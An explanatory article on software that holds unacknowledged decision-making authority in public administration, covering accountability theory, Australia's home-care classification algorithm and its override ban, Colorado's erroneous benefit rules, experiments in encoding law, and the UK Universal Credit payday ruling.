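# Automated systems that decide in public administration: unacknowledged authority and who answers for it

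## What does it mean for software to hold administrative authority?

Automated decision-making in public administration is the use of computer systems to make or help make decisions about individual cases, such as how much benefit a household receives, which visa applications get a closer look, or whether a driver owes a fine. The practice dates back to at least the mid-1960s, when the Dutch education ministry began to mechanise its student grants. Many of these systems work alongside an official. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), which advises Australian officials who commission new laws, covers systems that make a decision, recommend one, comment on the law for the person deciding, or summarise the file.

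When an official remains in the process, the law and the decision letter often name that official, or a superior, as the one who decides. This is sometimes accurate, but sometimes the official only passes on a result that the software has already determined. The software then holds a power over people that no statute gave it and no letter mentions. Distinguishing these situations requires some terms, mostly from administrative law, the branch of law that governs relations between government and citizens.

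### From the statute to the clerk

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body, under a legal power, that settles a particular person's rights, duties or benefits. A letter that fixes one pensioner's payment is an administrative decision, but a regulation that raises every pension by two per cent is not. According to *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the Government Legal Department's guide for civil servants, British courts can also review policies, advice, delays and failures to act.

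In an invented example, an Act of Parliament gives the Secretary of a department the power to pay tenants a reasonable contribution towards their rent, taking each household's circumstances into account. The Secretary cannot read forty thousand applications, so she signs an instrument that passes the power to the holders of certain posts, including a clerk in a local office. The clerk is now a delegate, an official authorised to exercise a power that the law gives to a minister or agency head. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Delegations* (2025) explains how this works in Australian federal law. The law generally treats the delegate's decision as the Secretary's own, and the Secretary must defend it before a court or tribunal. The delegate normally cannot pass the power on. The delegate must also be human, so a power to delegate does not allow delegation to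 a computer.

The word "reasonable" gives the clerk some discretion, the legal freedom to choose between lawful outcomes. If the Act had fixed the payment at half the rent, she would have a duty to pay exactly that sum. Even with discretion, an official must use a power reasonably, for its intended purpose, and with the relevant factors in mind, as the Government Legal Department explains.

A tenant who thinks the amount is wrong may be able to challenge it in two ways. In judicial review, a court checks whether the decision was lawful, not whether another amount would have been better. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Administrative decisions* (2025) lists the grounds in Australia, which include unfair procedure, errors of law and legal unreasonableness. In merits review, a reviewer considers the case afresh and can normally substitute a better decision. The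 Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) likens this to stepping into the original decision-maker's shoes. The reviewer looks for the "correct and preferable" decision, where correct means lawful and preferable means the best of the lawful options on the facts. If the law fixes the result once certain facts exist, the reviewer examines only the facts.

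### Who settled the amount?

Suppose the clerk now uses a contractor's program that calculates every award as half the rent, counting rent only up to 800 a month, minus a fifth of any income above 1,000. For a tenant who pays 900 in rent and earns 1,200, the program computes 0.5 × 800 − 0.2 × 200 = 360. The clerk signs a letter awarding that amount, as she signs every amount the program produces. The tenant's son uses a wheelchair, and no cheaper flat in the district has a lift. The Act makes that relevant, but the form has no field for it. A clerk who looked into the household's circumstances might have counted the full rent and awarded 410. On review, a court would ask whether ignoring the wheelchair made the decision unlawful. A merits reviewer could award the 410, because the Act still allows discretion even though the office has stopped using it.

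Formal authority, the legal power to decide, belongs to the Secretary and through her to the clerk. Effective authority is the power to settle the outcome in practice, and here the clerk does not have it. If the screen had shown 310, the letter would have awarded 310. A system's authority is unacknowledged when it has effective authority but the law, the agency or the decision letter does not identify it as the decision-maker. This can happen without anyone lying, since the clerk may sincerely believe that she decides.

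The Office of Parliamentary Counsel explains that a superior may give delegates general directions but usually may not direct them to use a statutory discretion in a particular way in a particular case. A manager who ordered the clerk to pay this tenant 360 would probably break that rule. Yet if staff always pay the amount on the screen, and the screen shows 360, the tenant gets the same payment without anyone ordering it.

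To say that the program holds effective authority is shorthand for saying that it determines the result whatever the clerk might have thought, and that neither the Act nor the letter treats its makers as decision-makers. One might object that the software holds no authority at all, and that the person who chose the figure of 800 does. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, takes roughly this view for its own legal purposes. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* treats a simple rule set in advance by a human as that human's decision, not the system's. The example given is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept. That business was entitled to choose, whereas the contractor who typed 800 had no power under the Act, never saw the tenant's case and does not appear in the letter.

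### Street, screen and system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) is the classic statement of the idea that computers move discretion from one group of people to another. It starts from Michael Lipsky's 1980 argument that welfare workers, police officers and other "street-level bureaucrats" make policy, because they choose how general rules apply to the person in front of them. It then describes two later stages of bureaucracy.

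| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Staff at the centre of the agency | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion in carrying out the law | Ample | Little | None |

Bovens and Zouridis's main case is the Dutch student grant. Under the old scheme, officials knew most of their applicants and had wide discretion. They could award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Officials first used computers to store records and print letters. But a printed decision needs a template, a template needs fixed categories, and fixed categories need standard data, so each automated step forced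 the step before it into a standard form. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they "merely pressed a button to indicate their acceptance of the computer's decisions".

In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment process in detail. Form processors replaced the grant officers, and the computer decided each application and printed the result. A person assessed a case only if the student objected. The process was more automated than before but less hidden, because the legislature had written it into law. How much a system does is separate from how openly the law recognizes it. Dutch speeding fines are a clearer example. From 1990 a camera photographed the number plate, and a central agency's computers used the file to issue a fine with no human involvement. The law fixed the amount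 by the excess speed. A prosecutor could once have reduced the fine for a driver who proved that a road sign was missing, but the new law did not permit it. The software took little discretion from officials because the legislature had already removed it.

In the grants system, by contrast, people still had to choose definitions, give vague terms a fixed meaning and decide which agencies' records to link. Bovens and Zouridis see the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who do this as the new equivalents of caseworkers. When the designers turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, they had to interpret the law, presumably for every student the rules touched. An administrative court rejected their interpretation. Bovens and Zouridis ask, "Who checks the developers and their systems?" They liken the developers' work to a form of legislation and note that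 the Netherlands never explicitly debated whether the change was desirable.

Bovens and Zouridis also see gains in automation. A program is not influenced by seeing who came by car, and Dutch research they cite found that decisions had better legal quality when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suspect that the screen-level stage, in which a person is only partly involved, may be the worst of the three.

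They also limited their claim to large agencies that process thousands of routine cases under a legal framework, and did not settle whether it applies to teaching, nursing and policing. Putri and Syahrina, in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (2026), reviewed 21 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025 and found that automation had reduced discretion more in labour-market services, where decisions were already standardised, and had left it most intact in policing. The evidence for this ranking of sectors is weak, because the policing result comes from a single study and 13 of the 21 studies concern welfare and health. The findings do count against the view that automation steadily reduces discretion in every office.

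Putri and Syahrina sort systems on a four-step scale: a system may prepare information, suggest a decision for a human to approve, carry out a decision unless a human intervenes, or replace the human. The clerk's program is formally on the second step, since nothing goes out without her signature, but in practice it works like the fourth because she signs out of habit. A flow chart that includes a human therefore doesn't show who holds effective authority. Software can also acquire that authority in several other ways.

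### Rules, scores and language models

The sophistication of a system is a poor guide to how much authority it holds, though people debating AI in government often assume that the risk grows with sophistication. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides the systems in use into five types.

Hand-coded systems apply rules that people wrote, like the contractor's formula. Glass-box and black-box systems learn their rules from past data and differ in whether an expert can inspect those rules. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania is a glass-box system. It scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using logistic regression, a method that multiplies each recorded fact x by a weight b estimated from old cases, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀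 + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)). An auditor can read the weights and see which facts raise a score. The learned logic of a black-box system, such as a deep neural network, is hard to read in this way, so auditors must instead test how the system behaves. An outside company usually trains general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, on broad bodies of data, and agencies then adapt them to particular tasks. Agentic systems take sequences of actions with some autonomy.

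A simple system can hold more authority than an advanced one. Florida, Texas and California have run benefit eligibility on hand-coded platforms whose rules settled people's legal entitlements. Rystrøm and colleagues trace the typical failures to wrongly coded rules, with caseworkers often reviewing only samples of the output before it became final. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on far more advanced models, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Somebody may have acted on that advice, but the chatbot settled no one's legal entitlement.

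The same contrast can arise inside one office. Suppose the clerk also has a language model that summarises each file, and she checks its summaries against the documents and often rewrites them. The model is far more capable than the contractor's one-line formula but has much less effect on what the tenant receives. If she stopped opening the files, a summary that left out the wheelchair could decide the case as firmly as the cap on rent does. The software's authority depends on where its output enters the procedure and what officials do with it.

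The software's sophistication does affect how hard it is to trace a result to its source. Someone who reads the contractor's code can find the figure of 800, but thousands of such rules together can be more than anyone can follow. Even a legible rule can do unexpected harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may deny them to women on maternity leave. Results from a language model are harder to trace, because the fluent explanation it produces on request may not reflect the actual basis of the output.

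### Answering for a decision

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. Scholars of automated government still use this definition. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which range from a fine to a ruined reputation. Bovens insisted on the possibility of consequences because it separates accountability from merely providing information. He also considered transparency insufficient for accountability. An agency could, for example, publish the contractor's code without any particular body having the task of examining it.

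Each part of the definition depends on having the right actor. Suppose a parliamentary committee summons the clerk and asks why the tenant received 360. She can explain that she signed the letter, but not why rent above 800 does not count, since she did not choose the cap and may not know that it exists. The committee can judge her diligence, and her managers can retrain or discipline her. That provides an explanation, a judgement and a consequence, but none of them applies to whatever settled the amount. The cap stays in the program, and the next tenant with a wheelchair in the family gets the same result.

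Bovens described a version of this difficulty in ordinary bureaucracies. He called it the problem of many hands, because so many people shape a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. One common answer is to have the minister or agency head answer to the outside world for everything, and then call subordinates to account in turn. On that view, the Secretary answers for the payment no matter who set it. This gives the tenant someone to hold responsible, but the Secretary can explain only what she learns from her subordinates. If the department believes that its clerks decide, she will question the clerks.

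The committee cannot summon the program either, since a program has no conduct to justify and nothing to lose. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues more generally that a chain of authorisation must end in a human decision-maker, and that a chain ending in an algorithm "has not been traced to anyone". The article bases this principle on what accountability requires, not on the quality of the system's outputs. The principle is open to dispute, since many tenants might care more about receiving the right amount than about who answers for it. If the principle holds, even a program that set fairer payments than any clerk would need a person to answer for it, whom the committee could ask why rent above 800 does not count.

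## What happened when an algorithm set home-care funding in Australia?

Since 1 November 2025 an algorithm has determined how much government-funded care older Australians can receive at home. The law gives this decision to officials, as in the invented rent scheme. The clerk in that scheme was free to depart from the figure on her screen but never did, whereas the Australian officials have instructions to accept the algorithm's result.

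The programme, Support at Home, pays for help with tasks such as showering and dressing, so that people can delay or avoid moving into a care home. Senator Nita Green, speaking for the government in debate, said that about 300,000 people had a continuing place by 31 March 2026 (Hansard, *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill*, 2026).

### From the interview to the funding level

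An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* describes the tool as a structured digital assessment of physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. The assessor can also use any of the tool's 11 clinically validated tests. One algorithm then converts the entries into a classification, which sets the level of funding. The classification can be a numbered Support at Home level, a place in the more basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or a finding that the person is ineligible for continuing help at home. Another algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for a place.

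Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three layers in the classification algorithm. The first covers what the person can do, the second covers how well their needs are already being met, and the third covers "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than similar ones. Suppose two women both need help to shower, but one lives with a daughter who helps every morning and the other lives alone. The first layer treats them alike, but the second distinguishes between them. If the woman who lives alone is also losing her memory, the third layer might distinguish her from other people who live alone and need the same help.

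The third layer consists of regression equations, the same kind of weighted sum that the Allegheny screening tool uses. The weights can make the difference between level 3 and level 4. The Aged Care Rules 2025, the regulations under the Aged Care Act, set out the first two layers but not these equations, so someone with only the Rules could not have worked out their own level. An official acknowledged the omission in an email of 19 October 2025 and said the department had taken the same approach with its algorithm for residential care. The official also wrote that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box, which is probably right if the experts have the equations.

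### The instruction to accept the outcome

Under section 65 of the Act, a human official called an assessment delegate approves a person's access to funded care. Under section 78, the delegate also decides the classification, following criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules.

On 31 October 2025, the day before the Act took effect, the department issued a new manual for assessors and delegates. Its talking points for managers stated that, for continuing home support, the "IAT Outcome" that the system generates "must be accepted by the assessor". The delegate cannot approve any level other than the one the tool recommends. The software still has an override button, but the department reserved it for residential care and short-term help, such as end-of-life care. It made no exception for First Nations people, though it advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests.

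Anyone who overrides the result must enter a reason, and the department planned to monitor use of the override button from the first day. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted, but it also planned to raise improper overrides with the assessors' employers through contract management. The national audit office (ANAO) reports in *Aged Care Single Assessment System* that those contracts run for five years and are worth $1.5 billion in total. The contracts give employers good reason to discourage overrides.

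The department called the new wording a clarification, but one of the questions it prepared for managers began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and the model answer did not dispute it. Officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that the decision to end overrides dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, reports that assessors had expected to keep that power. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, regards the result as a betrayal of what the group intended.

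The department cites section 81-10 of the Rules as the legal basis for its instruction against overrides. It reads the section as fixing the criteria for each level so tightly that no other level is possible. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the section does not mention overrides, and that nobody had told the parliamentary committee that scrutinised the Rules about such a ban. His point about the committee is fair. The missing mention of overrides proves less, because a rule that allows only one answer does not need to forbid the others. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that current law gives assessors no power to replace the result. The department's reading is harder to apply to the third layer, where a delegate must accept a result that depends on equations the Rules do not contain.

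The algorithm in effect decides the level of continuing support, and this authority is partly acknowledged. The department told assessors plainly that the output was final. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) describes the IAT as a system "designed to make decisions". But the Act still names the delegate, and a reader of section 78 would not learn that the delegate must adopt a computed result.

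At the April hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not change the result and their written observations did not count. According to The Medical Republic's summary of the answer, they were there to run the algorithm. This slightly understates their role, because they have to judge whether a woman who takes forty minutes to dress is managing alone or needs help, and their answer may change her level. The department blamed assessors' entries when the tool produced a wrong result. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that the department had "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.

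A delegate can request a correction within 42 days if an assessor recorded an answer wrongly, but there is nothing to correct if every answer is accurate and the funding level is still unsuitable for the person. An assessor who wants to help that person may be tempted to distort the answers, which would corrupt the data the department uses to refine the algorithm.

### A trial that did not test the algorithm

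When assessors asked how anyone could know that the algorithm was right, the department told managers to answer that it was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments. The 22,002 completed assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023, mainly to collect data for designing a classification system. According to Senator Anne Ruston, a sponsor of the override bill, the department confirmed in June 2026 that it had tested the algorithm only internally, never in the live trial. Both statements can be true because the department gathered the data before it built the algorithm.

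The department commissioned an outside review from the consultancy Taylor Fry, which examined the trial data but not the model. Taylor Fry considered whether the data was fit for building a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25, and it treated the possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision as important to its opinion. It wrote that its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove that human. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding directly.

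Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the two incontinence scales or the depression scale, probably because most did not meet the criteria for taking them. If so, the low numbers are not a defect, but they still leave less data on the people who need those tests. Few people took the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors that the tests were important.

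By the time the department ended overrides, it had evidence beyond the trial. It told the Ombudsman that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. However many past assessments are available, validating an algorithm requires comparing its results with a trustworthy standard, such as the independent judgement of several clinicians on cases not used to build it. Ruston told the Senate that nobody had clinically validated the tool.

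The clinical tests in the IAT have been validated only individually. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* points out that their error rates compound when an assessor combines them. If each of the 11 tests were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right in only 0.95¹¹, or 57 per cent, of assessments. With three tests, the figure would be 86 per cent. This calculation overstates the danger, since many errors would not change anyone's level, but it explains why validating each test separately does not validate the combined assessment.

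### How often is it wrong?

Nobody has published an error rate. The nearest substitute is the number of requests for the department to reconsider a decision, which people can make within 28 days of the notice. Aged Care Guide, an information site for older people and their families, reports 989 requests under the new system, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the 989. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes account for 541 of the finalised requests, and the other 65 are unexplained.

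Among the 224 requests that ended with a decision affirmed or changed, the department changed the decision in 59 per cent. This is weak evidence of the algorithm's general accuracy, because people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review and very few people ask. There were 170 requests in 2024–25, compared with more than 200,000 assessments. The figures also do not separate an assessor's mistake from a flaw in the algorithm, or show how many people ended up with more care.

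The steep rise may reflect more errors, but the programme was also new and had attracted bad publicity. Assessors could no longer override a doubtful result, so disagreements they would once have settled themselves now had to go to review.

The figures may also fail to capture the problem that critics describe. If the department is right that section 81-10 allows only one level for a given set of answers, a reviewer can correct the answers but cannot reject the level that accurate answers produce. An older woman with an unusual illness could then lose her review because the algorithm had worked as designed, and the department would record her case as affirmed.

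Other evidence has similar limits. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. The examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and providers have a financial interest in higher funding. Overrides would have been a better source, because each one records that a trained assessor saw the person and disagreed with the result. The department gave up its most direct measure of that disagreement when it forbade overrides for continuing support.

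### The case for consistency

The government had a serious reason for wanting less individual discretion. Green told the Senate that under the previous programme, people with very similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20 to 25 per cent of the packages approved in 2024–25 were at level 4, the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60 per cent. An algorithm assigns the same level to the same answers in Perth and in Hobart, however charming or persistent the family is.

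Senator Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens replied that people in one place might have more complex needs. She is right that the raw shares do not rule this out, although a gap between roughly a quarter and 60 per cent is a lot for differences in need to explain. A fair test would compare people with similar recorded needs across jurisdictions. The 2024–25 assessments might allow such a comparison, but Green did not cite one.

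A consistent algorithm can still be wrong, however. The Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) complains that the algorithm leaves people with motor neurone disease, a fatal condition that progressively weakens the muscles, without basic support. If that is true, treating them all alike would make matters worse, because no assessor could correct the result.

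The government's other argument was cost. Green said the override bill would be expensive and would lengthen waits by an estimated five months. With a fixed budget, a 10 per cent rise in the average cost of a place means about 9 per cent fewer places, so a higher level for one person can mean a longer wait for somebody else. Green also said that $4 billion in unspent care funding had built up under the old programme, a sign that some packages were larger than people could use, although a shortage of care workers might have had the same effect.

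Allman-Payne took the cost estimate as support for her view that the department had designed the tool to save money. The estimate implies that assessors would raise many people's levels if they could. That could be because the algorithm gives people too little or because assessors would give them too much, and without a measure of accuracy, neither side can show which.

The department could also have pursued consistency without banning overrides. The software already prompts for a reason and the department already monitors the button, so the department could have allowed overrides and looked for regions or employers with unusually many. This would have cost more than a ban and left some variation, but assessors could have helped people whose cases did not fit.

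### What Parliament and the Ombudsman did

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. On 2 July the Senate passed the override bill, which the Greens, the conservative Coalition and Pocock co-sponsored. Only the governing Labor Party opposed it, according to The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*. The bill would let assessors use their professional judgement to override the algorithm. It would also require decision notices to explain how the algorithm and the assessor each influenced the result, and let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a new assessment.

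Green objected that the assessor's discretion would have no limits, because the bill stops both the tool and the Rules from restricting it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that, on the same day, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a new, government-designed layer of human intervention. A bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. Assessors still had no power to override the tool when the Ombudsman reported in October.

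Later that July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the IAT, long waits and the structure of co-payments among the features of the programme that were "all too often accelerating decline". The submission does not separate their effects, so it does not show how much harm the algorithm did by itself.

The Ombudsman's main finding, published on 26 October 2026, was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The public could not tell from the available information how answers led to results, and the department had not complied with two recommendations on automated decisions from the Robodebt Royal Commission, an inquiry into an earlier welfare-debt scheme. The Ombudsman did not test whether the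 algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong, so the criticism would stand even if most people were getting the right level.

The Ombudsman also said that, without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, the department's official had written that it was not one. The official meant that an expert could understand the algorithm, while the Ombudsman meant that outsiders had too little information to understand it. The department published details of the classification algorithm on 6 October, shortly before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts would be able to reproduce a person's result.

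The Ombudsman recommended a narrower override power than the one in the Senate's bill. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to the government's plan, which was narrower still.

| | Who could change the result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | The assessor | When professional judgement supports a different result |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | The assessment delegate | When the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests |
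| Government's plan | The System Governor, who runs the aged care system | When complex or exceptional circumstances escape the tool |

The Ombudsman's version meets much of Green's objection to unlimited discretion, because a delegate would need a clinical or welfare reason to act. The government's plan sends the case to an authority further from the interviewer. It also depends on how officials define "exceptional", and an algorithm that slightly underrates thousands of ordinary applicants would produce no exceptional cases.

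The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* inquiry was due to report on 24 November. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports that the inquiry recommended reviewing what older people pay and giving clinicians the power to override the algorithms. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) calls the inquiry's report an interim one and sensibly notes that overrides in general do not repair the software. An override helps only the applicants whose assessors notice that something is wrong.

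The government plans to open its route for exceptional cases in January 2027, according to EconoTimes. Independent reviewers will also examine how the tool classifies and prioritises people, and Parliament should receive their report by mid-2027. Officials will therefore probably have to start deciding which cases are exceptional before the reviewers have reported.

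## By what routes does software come to decide?

In Australia, the department told officials in writing to accept the algorithm's result. Software can also come to determine outcomes without such an instruction, and sometimes without anyone intending it.

### Rewriting the law in code

In September 2004 Colorado launched a computer system to work out who qualified for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. The contractor EDS built a rules engine, which supplied the general logic, and the state's programmers wrote the eligibility rules into decision tables. The engine ran each applicant's details through the tables and recommended a result, which a caseworker reviewed and made final.

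*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the tables between the launch and April 2007. One applied income and asset limits to women with breast or cervical cancer, though neither federal nor state law set such limits. Another denied Medicaid to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Some rules wrongly granted benefits, such as one that gave food stamps to students who worked too few hours to qualify. Citron relies heavily on the notes that accompanied corrections, so the count probably leaves out incorrect rules that nobody found.

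Such rules can arise when a programmer simplifies the law. Federal law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions, which refer to still others. A programmer who prefers yes-or-no questions may code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

Citron argues that programmers who do this are making rules, whether or not they mean to. American agencies normally have to invite public comment before they adopt a general rule, and offer notice and a hearing when they decide an individual's case. A line in a decision table both sets a general rule and applies it to individuals, but neither procedure covers it. An applicant who is refused can't easily tell whether the system got her facts or the law wrong.

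*The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes most of these errors to "mistake or inattention". Even an accidental error in the table works like a rule, because it affects everyone it describes until somebody corrects it, whereas a caseworker's slip affects one applicant. Colorado never adopted an income limit for cancer patients, and such a limit would have had no legal force, but it still decided their cases.

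Staff who knew that a result was wrong could not always correct it directly. Some entered fictitious data to get around the errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. A newspaper reported the cancer problem in May 2005, but programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5 per cent. Those figures do not separate coding errors from other problems with a new system.

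Colorado's programmers were working on a huge system, which the state had piloted for only 20 days. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment with a simpler task, enforcing speed limits, which are about as clear as law gets. Researchers in the United States recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write programs that would count the violations and issue mock tickets.

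The University of Oxford's commentary on the experiment explains that even here the programmers had to make assumptions, because speeding laws were not written for continuous measurement. If a sensor takes one reading a second, a driver who stays above the limit for five minutes produces 300 readings over it. The speed limit itself does not determine whether the program should issue one ticket, 300, or a new one each time the driver slows down and speeds up again, so the programmer decides.

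In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams a harder text, an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code, and asked each to build a program that would tell people how it applied to their debts. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The extract covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans, and a correct program has to assess each kind separately. Only two of the 15 did. Some stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had student loans would not find out whether bankruptcy might cancel them.

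The extract also contains a vague phrase, "undue hardship". Student debt normally survives bankruptcy, but not if repaying it would cause such hardship, which courts have developed tests for. None of the teams made up only of computer scientists noticed that the phrase was legally ambiguous. Six copied it into the program and left users to interpret it, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one dropped the exception.

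The law students did notice, but five of the six mixed teams then made the courts' tests stricter, because a strict test is easier to code. Many of the students replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people living above it. The advice a debtor received therefore depended on which team wrote the program.

One of the six mixed teams and one of the other nine produced a correct program, so the experiment is too small to show that adding a lawyer makes no difference. The participants were also students, not professionals with months to work on the task. The shift towards strictness is more worrying, because anyone who has to turn a vague standard into a number faces the same temptation to be strict.

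Legal training does not remove the difficulty of interpreting legislation when turning it into code. In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues had legally trained participants code parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Checks on the form of the code made the participants' versions significantly more alike, though similar versions can still share the same misreading. Witt and colleagues found that difficulties of interpretation remained after these checks.

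A court could settle the correct reading of a statute, but usually not before the software is in use. Huggins explains in *Addressing Disconnection* that Australian courts interpret a statute only when a dispute about somebody's immediate right, duty or liability comes before them, so designers cannot ask for a ruling while they build. By the time a claimant brings a case, the program may have applied the wrong reading to thousands of people. Each amendment to a statute can also leave the code out of date, and Australia's Social Security Act changed about once a month on average between 2013 and 2017.

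### When the system has no place for the answer

Software can also exclude a lawful outcome by leaving no way to enter it. In 2005, Florida's online form for public assistance made applicants choose their status from a menu. The menu had no option for relatives applying on a child's behalf, although state law let them apply. A grandmother raising her grandson could not get past that question, and Citron notes that caseworkers could not overrule the form because there was no other way to apply. New York's menu for food stamps left out a category of immigrants who had suffered domestic violence, until a court ordered the city to fix it. Exclusions like these are hard to detect because people who never manage to apply are never formally refused, so refusal statistics don't count them.

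Sometimes the limits of software shape the law before anyone writes it. A legal-services worker in Massachusetts told Citron's audience at a Harvard event that IT specialists in the state had talked officials out of benefit policies that would be hard to automate. A similar concern for automation affected Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes.

Universal Credit is assessed in monthly periods that start from the date of the person's claim. A computer adds up the wages received in each period. A parent can earn a certain amount, the work allowance, without losing benefit, and the computer deducts 63p for every pound above it. Danielle Johnson, who worked in a school kitchen, claimed on 31 August 2017, so her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. When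 the month ended on a weekend or bank holiday, her wages arrived early and fell into the previous period, which might already contain a payday.

The effect can be calculated from the figures in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). Johnson earned £472 a month, her maximum award was about £950, and the work allowance was then £192.

| Paydays in the period | Wages counted | Deduction | Award |
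|---|---|---|---|
| One | £472 | 0.63 × (472 − 192) = £176.40 | £773.60 |
| Two | £944 | 0.63 × (944 − 192) = £473.76 | £476.24 |
| None | £0 | £0 | £950.00 |

Two ordinary months bring in £1,547.20 of benefit, while a month with two paydays and a month with none bring in £1,426.24, which is £120.96 less. The difference is 63 per cent of one work allowance, which Johnson loses because she has no wages to set it against in the month without a payday. Someone with her dates had four periods without a payday in 2018 and would have lost about £484. Johnson spoke of losing £500 a year. Somebody with the same job who had claimed in the middle of the month would have lost nothing.

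Unlike Colorado's program, this one was applying the law correctly, although its calculations looked wrong at first. A lower court held that the regulations allowed an adjustment, but the Court of Appeal disagreed, "with some reluctance". It read the regulations as requiring the department to count wages when they arrived, partly because the drafters wanted a computer to calculate awards without an official having to work out which month each payment belonged to.

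Johnson and three other mothers still won. The court held that the government had acted irrationally by refusing to make an exception for paydays that move because of weekends and bank holidays. English courts rarely find a minister irrational, but the losses here were arbitrary, predictable and likely to affect tens of thousands of people, and they conflicted with the benefit's purpose of encouraging work. Claire Woods, another of the four, turned down a promotion. She also put off her plan to become an occupational therapist, because the National Health Service pays its staff on the last working day of the month.

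The government's defence rested largely on the difficulty of changing the computer system, which had already cost £1.3 billion. One official said that a calculator able to change assessment periods would cost many hundreds of millions more, and another said that solving this problem would cost at least £7.35 million. Correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half. The number of people affected was uncertain, but if it was 85,000, as was possible, one correction for each would take 127,500 hours, or a year's work for about 75 people. That is a modest expense for a benefit designed to reach 6.5 million households. The judges pointed out that the government had amended the regulations many times before "without fatally upsetting the computer".

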